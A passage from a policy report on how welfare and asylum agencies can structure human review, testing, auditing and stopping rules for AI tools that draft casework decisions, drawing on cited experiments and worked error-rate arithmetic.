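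Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested two kinds of AI help on 450 people in Germany who had to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law that each post broke. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one recommended law with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Everyone with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on another. For the post with wrong help, the version with competing arguments gave stronger arguments for the wrong law than for the others.

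When the AI was wrong, 74% of people shown competing arguments chose the right law, compared with 46% of those shown a single recommendation. Both groups had AI help, so the result does not show how either compares with people working alone. Competing arguments helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible, which is also when a caseworker most needs help.

When the AI was right, people did slightly worse with competing arguments (82% compared with 86.7%). This difference could be due to chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues could not show that the two designs were equally accurate either. If both estimates are correct, the average effect of competing arguments depends on e, the share of cases in which the AI is wrong:

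28e − 4.7(1 − e)

Competing arguments would raise accuracy when e is above about 14%. At 10%, the error rate that Nevada's contract target would imply, they would lower accuracy by 1.4 points. If the small loss was just chance, they would help at any error rate.

Participants also took longer, with the median time rising from 204 to 236 seconds when the AI was right. Their written reasons for their reports did not improve, so an applicant might get a better decision with an equally poor explanation.

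Participants in this experiment chose between laws based on a short post, and none of them decided a welfare or asylum claim. A caseworker often has to find out what happened from a long file. If the model misses the maintenance log that records the warehouse worker's complaints, the arguments on both sides will omit it. The arguments may still look balanced and complete, which could make the caseworker less inclined to open the file.

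### Extra protection against refusals

A wrongful refusal can leave someone without income or send them back to persecution, so an agency could require a second person to review every refusal before it goes out. This adds less protection if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and the first caseworker stops 50 of those. A second reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors leaves 25 wrongful refusals. She may catch fewer, because these are the errors her colleague missed. If she catches only 20%, 40 wrongful refusals still go out. At 20 minutes for each of the 950 refusals left after the first check, the second check takes about 317 hours. That is about 13 hours per error caught if she catches half, and 32 if she catches 20%. The second reviewer is more likely to notice something new if she reads the file before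 she sees the draft or her colleague's reasons.

The rule for which decisions get a second review also creates incentives for caseworkers. In Catalonia, according to Agudo and colleagues, a second person must validate any change that an official makes to RisCanvi's rating. Like Nevada's investigations of disagreements, this makes it easier to agree with the software than to correct it. Reviewing every refusal, whether or not the caseworker followed the draft, avoids that incentive but encourages caseworkers to approve applications, because approving becomes quicker than refusing. In unemployment cases, wrongly granting benefits can be unfair to employers, and recipients may later have to repay the money.

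A stricter option is to let the model draft only grants and have caseworkers write every refusal. No applicant would then lose a claim because of a fabricated sentence in a draft refusal. The agency would lose much of the time saving, since refusals usually need more explanation.

Having the model draft only approvals fails if the model also chooses which cases get a draft. A caseworker who finds no draft in a file will take its absence as a recommendation to refuse. To avoid this, she should decide first and ask for a draft only if she grants the claim. The agency would also need a rule for partial grants, because a draft that approves too little money can harm an applicant.

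### What the applicant can do

All of these designs rely on the agency's staff, but the applicant often knows the facts of her case better than anyone in the office. Telling her that a model summarised her interview or drafted her decision takes almost no effort. Notice alone will not correct errors, and if every letter carries the same sentence about AI, most people will probably ignore it. Notice is most useful when the agency specifies what the tool produced, because a false summary and a wrongly cited rule require different checks.

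An applicant who sees the summary or draft can correct errors in it, such as the wrong detention date in the asylum example. She is less likely to notice an omission than a false statement, because she may not know that a missing detail, such as her reason for not going to the police, matters legally.

Applicants need to see the draft before the agency decides. After that, the caseworker has to admit a mistake to change the decision, and the applicant may already have lost her income. Agencies could keep the delay short by sending only the facts that a refusal would depend on. A warehouse worker, for example, could get the message "We understand that you never told your employer about the brakes. Is that right?" He could answer in a minute and attach proof.

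When an agency asks applicants to check a model's summary of their case, it should not treat silence as agreement, because people move house, miss messages or cannot read the language. Asylum caseworkers also look for inconsistencies between an applicant's statements. If an applicant corrects the model's mistake and caseworkers treat the correction as a change in her story, she would have been safer leaving the mistake alone. The file should therefore keep the model's summary separate from her own evidence.

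Written reasons protect applicants better if each factual finding names the document and page behind it. Suppose a warehouse worker reads in his decision, "You did not raise the problem with your employer (your statement, page 2)." He can turn to that page and see that he wrote he had reported the brakes twice. But a draft can cite real pages and leave out the one that helps the applicant, so caseworkers should also have to name the main evidence in the applicant's favour and explain why they rejected it.

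An appeal gives the applicant a new decision-maker, who ideally has not seen the draft. But the refusal may repeat the draft word for word, and the appeal judge has to address the refusal. She could still hear the applicant and read the original evidence before reading the refusal, though the experiments on judging first suggest that even this would not fully remove the draft's influence. Nevada uses the tool at the appeal stage, so a fresh view there would have to come from a further review.

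### Why appeals miss many errors

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the applicant notices it, contests it and wins. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 80 applicants. If half of them can tell what went wrong, half of those appeal, and three-quarters of those who appeal win, appeals correct 80 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 15 of the refusals and leave 65 in place. These shares are invented, but even fairly generous ones leave most of the errors uncorrected.

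Kémy Adé could see that the job duties in her letter were not hers. Omissions can be harder for applicants to notice. If a summary leaves out a crucial sentence, every statement in the resulting letter might still be true, and if a caseworker never asks the right question, the applicant may not find out that the answer would have mattered.

Many people who notice an error lack the means to challenge it. They may need a lawyer, time off work or documents from a former employer, and they need money to live on while they wait. When only a few weeks of benefit are at stake, giving up can be sensible even for someone who is sure to win.

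These obstacles tend to affect the same people. An applicant who needed an interpreter may be more likely to get a faulty summary, and she will also find it harder to read the refusal and write an appeal. Appeals may therefore be least useful to the applicants whose cases the tool summarizes worst. Letting applicants correct errors before the decision helps more of them, as long as the agency writes in their language and follows up when they don't reply.

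### How strong the evidence is

| Design | Grade of evidence cited | Result or main argument | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a finished draft | Tested in casework, for draft questions in Colorado; tested elsewhere for planted errors | Colorado's caseworkers edited most drafts; doctors missed most planted errors | Reviewers edit the draft and leave the error in |
| Judgment recorded first | Tested elsewhere | Better first judgments, mixed results for final ones | The later draft still sways the caseworker |
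| AI check after the decision | Tested elsewhere; simulated for SNAP payments | Doctors improved more often than they got worse | False flags, and facts that are not in the file |
| Links to passages in the file | Tested elsewhere | Sources raised accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8% when the AI was wrong | People rarely open them, and omissions have no link |
| Arguments for and against each outcome | Tested elsewhere | 28 points more accurate than a single recommendation when the AI was wrong | Both sides can lack the same fact |
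| Second reviewer for refusals | Argued only | A second chance to catch an error | Both reviewers miss the same plausible errors |
| Drafting limited to grants | Argued only | Caseworkers write every refusal themselves | A missing draft hints at refusal |
| Notice | Argued only, with Adé's case as an example | Gives applicants a reason to check | People ignore a standard sentence |
| Sight of the draft and correction before the decision | Argued only | The applicant knows the facts best | No reply, or a correction that counts against her |
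| Reasons tied to evidence | Argued only, with Adé's case as an example | Makes false statements easier to find | The draft leaves out helpful evidence |
| Appeal to someone who has not seen the draft | Argued only | A fresh look at the evidence | Many people cannot detect the error or afford to appeal |

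## How to test and monitor a drafting tool

Researchers have tested few of these forms of review on caseworkers who decide claims. An agency that adopts a drafting tool therefore has to find out for itself how often the drafts are wrong and how often its staff notice. It can do this in five stages, starting with one in which mistakes can't affect any applicant.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
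|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The tool drafts old cases for which experts have worked out the answers | How often drafts are wrong, and in which kinds of case | What caseworkers do with the drafts |
| Silent running | The tool drafts live cases, but caseworkers don't see the drafts | Whether it copes with current files, poor scans and recent rules | What caseworkers do with the drafts |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who works with drafts | Whether the tool makes decisions better, worse or faster | Rare errors, and habits that take months to form |
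| Staged rollout | Offices get the tool one after another, in random order | Effects under real targets and backlogs | Effects after the last office has it |
| Random audit | Experts redo a random sample of finished cases for as long as the tool is in use | The current rate of serious errors | Whether the tool caused them, unless some cases go without it |

### Old cases with checked answers

Old decisions are a poor answer key for testing a drafting tool because they contain caseworkers' mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in medicine, where all 98 of the clinicians' reference notes it checked had at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript. For a benchmark, two experts should decide each case from the file without seeing the old outcome, and a third should settle their disagreements.

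Scoring a draft by how closely its wording matches an old ruling is not a reliable test of its accuracy. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) cites research on software documentation in which generated texts scored well on similarity but contained factual errors.

The answer key also has to include "not enough evidence yet" as a possible answer. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues used Colorado's training materials to help write 250 questions on unemployment law, and left decisive facts out of 56% of them. On average, the four AI systems they tested recognised only 15% of the incomplete cases and gave a firm answer to the rest. The systems date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

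The benchmark needs complete cases too, or a tool that always asked for more evidence would get a perfect score. When the team instructed GPT-5.2 not to decide a case if facts were missing, its accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. The team also developed a method that makes a model list the legal requirements and check each against the facts. With a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method scored 89% on both kinds of case. Afane and colleagues point out that real files contain vague or conflicting accounts, whereas their questions have a clearly missing fact.

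### Silent running beside live work

In silent running, the tool drafts a decision, but the caseworker decides without seeing it, so the draft can't influence her. The agency can then compare two independent answers. It should send experts every case in which the caseworker and the tool disagree, along with a random sample of those in which they agree, because both can make the same mistake.

Suppose the tool and the caseworkers disagree on whether to grant 100 of 1,000 claims. Experts side with the tool in 40 of these and with the caseworkers in 60. They also check 300 of the 900 agreed cases and find that both were wrong in six, which suggests 18 shared errors in all 900. The estimates are then:

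- tool: 60 + 18 = 78 wrong outcomes (7.8%)
- caseworkers: 40 + 18 = 58 wrong outcomes (5.8%)

This measures how accurate the agency's own staff are, which the agency needs to know to judge the tool. It also identifies people whom a caseworker has wrongly refused, and the agency should correct those decisions at once.

### The trial and the rollout

In the randomised trial, the same experts should review decisions from both groups. Lijo (2026) adds in *Counting the Bandages* that the experts should not know which decisions had AI help. The trial has to be large. In the earlier UK example, detecting a rise in faulty decisions from 5% to 8% took about 1,060 decisions per group.

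Testing the tool on closed cases is safe, but only a trial on live claims can measure how applicants answer questions and whether they appeal. During the live trial, a second caseworker who hasn't seen the draft should check each refusal in the group where caseworkers use the tool.

Magesh and colleagues recommend a gradual rollout with continued evaluation instead of a single decision to adopt or reject. If offices get the tool in random order, those still waiting serve as a comparison group. Once every office has the tool, the agency can keep a comparison group only by permanently handling some cases, say 5%, without drafts. Those cases would also keep caseworkers in practice at writing decisions themselves in case the tool fails.

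### The Stanford cycle and its alternatives

Ho and colleagues propose a cycle for adopting chatbots that answer questions about benefits. The agency first measures how well its staff do the job now. It then picks a tool for the weakest part of the service and pilots it with a small, representative group of users. Reviewers check a random sample of the answers, and the agency compares the results with those of its staff. The agency keeps measuring after it adopts the tool. The IRS already does this for its telephone staff by reviewing a random sample of recorded calls, and it reported that 91.4% of answers on tax law were accurate in 2023.

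The cycle needs two changes for drafting tools. First, the agency can decide at random who gets a draft, which is more reliable than adjusting the comparison. It has to adjust when comparing a chatbot with phone calls, because people choose between them and bring different questions to each. Ho and colleagues want field experiments or randomised trials for systems that decide claims automatically, and a tool that proposes a ruling is similar enough to need the same tests. Second, the agency has to measure the catch rate, because a caseworker reviews the draft before a decision reaches the applicant.

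Other approaches are cheaper but produce less evidence. For large IT contracts, California requires an evaluation form with yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, stayed within budget and met the contract's requirements. Vendors' demonstrations to the Colorado team were almost entirely about speed. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that the rules on AI in New York's courts call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates, and rely instead on training, checklists and human review. A checklist can show that somebody reviewed a draft, but not how many errors the review caught.

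### What to measure

The agency should count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately. Suppose 1,000 decisions contain 20 wrongful refusals and 40 wrongful grants without the tool, but 35 wrongful refusals and 15 wrongful grants with it. Total errors fall from 60 to 50, but 15 more eligible people are refused. In the test by Afane and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the checklist method wrongly declared the applicant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Its overall accuracy of 42% does not show that tendency.

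The audit should count omissions separately from other errors. To find them, an expert should list the decisive facts from the file before she opens the draft. Software can't yet replace her. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of having a model compare a medical note with the transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with an added or altered fact from clean ones, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing facts. Having a model list the facts first helped, but the better of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission.

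Besides the catch rate, Williams says to measure how often people accept correct output. An agency that ignored this second rate could be misled by caseworkers who rewrite every draft, including correct ones.

When an agency measures how long casework takes with a drafting tool, it has to include the time staff spend reviewing the drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own. The agency should also choose its measure in advance. Lijo reanalysed a trial with software developers and found that the slowdown on the same 246 tasks was either 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average used. For an agency with a backlog, the most useful figure is total staff hours divided by the number of decisions.

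Lijo also proposes a way to weigh time against errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes per case but lets through three extra errors per 100 cases, it saves time overall only if correcting an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. This works for office memos, but staff minutes can't measure the harm of a wrongful asylum refusal. A benefits agency should publish the time saved and the extra errors side by side and not let one offset the other.

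The agency should also record how many questions, letters and requests for documents each applicant gets, and how many days they wait. Otherwise a tool could save staff time by giving applicants more to do.

Finally, the agency should compare error rates by language, nationality and disability. It should use error rates rather than grant rates because grant rates can differ for legitimate reasons, such as conditions in the applicants' home countries. A random sample of 1,000 cases will include only about 30 from a group that makes up 3% of applicants, so the agency has to draw extra cases from small groups. If it doesn't record disability, it can at least compare applicants who asked for adjustments, such as breaks during an interview, with those who didn't.

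### Agreement, satisfaction and appeals

Agencies already have easier figures, but these don't measure correctness. Nevada, for example, requires 90% agreement with state workers, who may make the same mistakes as the tool.

Satisfaction can rise without improvement in the work, as it did in Colorado. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display for checking the work of AI agents. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

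A low appeal rate can even be a bad sign. Suppose wrongful refusals rise from 50 to 80, but the new letters are so fluent that the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal falls from 30% to 15%. Their appeals would fall from 15 to 12, and the agency could mistake the drop for an improvement in its decisions.

### Testing caseworkers with known errors

Seeded errors are mistakes that testers put into drafts on purpose. The testers give the drafts to caseworkers and measure the catch rate, which is the share of seeded errors that the caseworkers correct.

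Good seeded errors are hard to make. To seed an omission in a summary of the asylum interview described earlier, the testers would delete the sentence about the police chief's cousin and make sure that no other sentence reveals the same fact. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note 126 times, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failed attempts, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

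Planted errors should also resemble the tool's own mistakes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. Litvak notes that planted errors may differ from those in real papers. An agency can reduce this problem by planting mistakes that experts found during silent running.

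Most drafts in the test should be correct, because caseworkers who find a mistake in every second draft will stay unusually alert. If 5% of drafts contain a planted mistake, a test with 100 planted mistakes needs 2,000 drafts, or 40 for each of 50 caseworkers. Testers can also use the correct drafts to measure how often caseworkers make a correct draft worse.

The agency should report the catch rate by staff experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures suggest that a test on senior staff alone would overstate the catch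 rate, but they don't predict what the rate would be in casework, because a tool with so many errors would be unusual.

Altered drafts must never reach a live decision. The safest method is to test with closed cases in a separate copy of the case system that cannot send letters or change payments. Each altered draft should carry a hidden label, and the live system should refuse any document that has one. Someone outside the test should keep a list of the altered drafts and search the live system for them afterwards. Using live cases would be more realistic, but a caseworker might remember a false statement after the testers had removed it, which would put a real applicant at risk.

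### What 80 out of 100 means

Suppose caseworkers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors. The usual 95% range for the true catch rate is

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.80 ± 0.08

or 72% to 88%. If 100 of every 1,000 live drafts are wrong, about 20 errors get through, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 28.

This assumes that each catch or miss is independent. If only ten caseworkers took part, with ten seeds each, one careless person could account for half the misses. With a modest correlation of 0.1 among each person's results, the 100 seeds carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the range widens to between 69% and 91%. It is better to test many caseworkers with a few seeds each.

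The mix of errors can matter more than the sample size. Say that 60 of the seeds were false statements, of which caseworkers caught 56 (93%), and 40 were omissions, of which they caught 24 (60%). If four-fifths of the tool's real errors are omissions, the expected catch rate in live work is

0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 60% ≈ 67%

and 33 errors get through instead of 20. A mix like that is realistic. In three audits of AI-drafted medical notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. The gap in catch rates is less certain, because they also cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

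### Random audits and the rule of three

Besides running seeded tests of reviewers, an agency can audit the decisions that applicants receive. If experts redo 300 randomly chosen cases and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, after n cases with no serious errors, the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For an agency that decides 20,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would mean serious errors affecting about 200 people.

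The limit applies only to the whole group that the agency sampled. If 100 of the 300 cases were refusals, the rate of serious errors among refusals could still be as high as 3%. The limit also holds only if the auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could be as high as about 2% even after a clean audit of 300 cases.

Lijo uses the same arithmetic to work out when people could stop checking drafts. In one example, a missed error takes ten hours to correct, and a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find one. Checking then saves time if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Establishing that the error rate is below that threshold takes 352 correct drafts in a row. Any harm to the applicant beyond those ten hours would lower the threshold and increase the number of drafts needed.

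### Results for simple and complex cases

The agency should also report results for simple and complex cases separately. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested a model on notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each note showed progress on an activity in the family's service plan, such as learning to control anger. It did not draft decisions. One researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes from 100 cases by hand and consulted agency staff about the ambiguous ones.

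| Length of case | Agreement with the human labels | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388 days or more | 73.0% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model missed about the same share of relevant notes in every group, but it wrongly suggested a larger share of the irrelevant ones in longer cases. In a file with 100 irrelevant notes, a caseworker would have to discard about 27 wrong suggestions in a short case and 47 in one that lasted 233 to 387 days. An agency that tested the tool only on short cases would expect much better results than its staff would get in longer ones, where they most need help finding relevant notes.

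Individual notes were about the same length in all four groups, so note length does not explain the decline. In long cases, new problems often made the plan outdated. For example, a parent might be under house arrest while the plan still called for better communication with the child. The model also interpreted phrases such as "support system" too broadly, and the researchers had removed names that would have shown who was doing what. The model was a small version of Llama 3.1, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But even the agency's staff had to discuss some of the notes before they could agree.

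Case length is only a proxy for complexity, and the longest cases did not produce the worst results. A welfare or asylum agency could instead group its test cases by the number of documents, the length of the interview, whether an interpreter was used, and whether the accounts conflict.

### Updates to the model or the rules

A test result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. When Afane and colleagues ran their checklist method on other models, Gemini 3 was more likely to decide without enough facts, while GPT-5.2 was more likely to ask for them. An agency that switched between the two could change how often applicants face extra questions, even if its instructions stayed the same. The agency should have the supplier keep the version fixed. Before any switch, it should rerun the benchmark and run the new version alongside the old one without using the new version's drafts.

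The agency should also repeat the seeded test. In Lijo's mathematical model, a sensible reviewer checks less as the drafts improve, so about as many errors get through as before until the drafts are good enough to need no checking. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on drafts of business briefs, each with nine figures to check. When its instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. That experiment involved no people, but an agency should be careful about telling caseworkers that the new version is much better.

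When a rule changes, experts have to update the answer key. They should also add cases from just before and just after the change, because a tool can apply a new income limit to an old claim or an old limit to a new claim.

### When to stop

The agency should decide before launch what result would make it switch the tool off. Once it has spent the money and its staff depend on the drafts, managers will find reasons to carry on. Australia's government kept the Robodebt scheme running after tribunals ruled against the scheme.

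Suppose the agency audits 300 decisions a month, accepts a serious error rate of 1%, and agrees to stop using the tool if auditors find eight or more serious errors in a month. At a true rate of 1%, they would find three on average, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 1% each month. If the rate rose to 4%, the audit would have about a 90% chance of triggering a stop each month. If it rose to 2%, the chance would be only about 25%, so the agency also needs a limit on total errors over several months. The workload is realistic, since the Home Office reviewed about 250 asylum decisions a month in the year to October 2025.

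The agency should stop the tool as soon as it finds certain errors, without waiting for statistics, such as an invented fact in a refusal that has already gone out or the same wrong rule in two drafts. If the fault affects only one type of claim, the agency can pause the tool for that type alone. Someone who is not accountable for the backlog should have the power to stop the tool.

### Reopening past cases

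Stopping the tool does not help people who have already received a wrong decision. If auditors find five serious errors in 300 cases drawn at random from 20,000 decisions, the best estimate is about 330 serious errors in total, and correcting only those five leaves the rest in place. Australia's department did something similar when it applied each tribunal ruling only to the person who had won.

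An agency can trace some faults to the cases they affected if it keeps the model version, the retrieved passages, the draft and the caseworker's edits for each case. For example, if the tool retrieved last year's income limit for six weeks, the agency can find every draft that used it. It should then recheck the refusals first, pay what it owes without waiting for people to apply, and waive expired appeal deadlines.

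Omissions are harder to trace because the tool can drop a different fact in each case. The agency would have to redo a larger sample of cases from the affected period and, if the error rate is high, review all the refusals. If the fault led the agency to grant claims wrongly, it should be slow to demand money back from people who answered every question truthfully.

### What to publish

The agency should publish its test plan and stopping rules before it has any results, so that it cannot change the target later. When it reports the results, it should give counts as well as percentages, and state the sampling method, the model version and the instructions given to the model. The Home Office's figure of 23% for wary caseworkers represented six people out of 26, and fewer people would have quoted it if the Home Office had reported the count.

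An agency could publish a set of invented test cases and keep a second set secret for retesting. Publishing every test case would let a supplier tune the tool to the test, and real files contain private information. Afane and colleagues similarly released their questions but could not release Colorado's guides for caseworkers. The agency should also report each time it pauses the tool, why it did so and how many cases it reopened, since applicants with an old refusal may have no other way to learn that the decision could be wrong.
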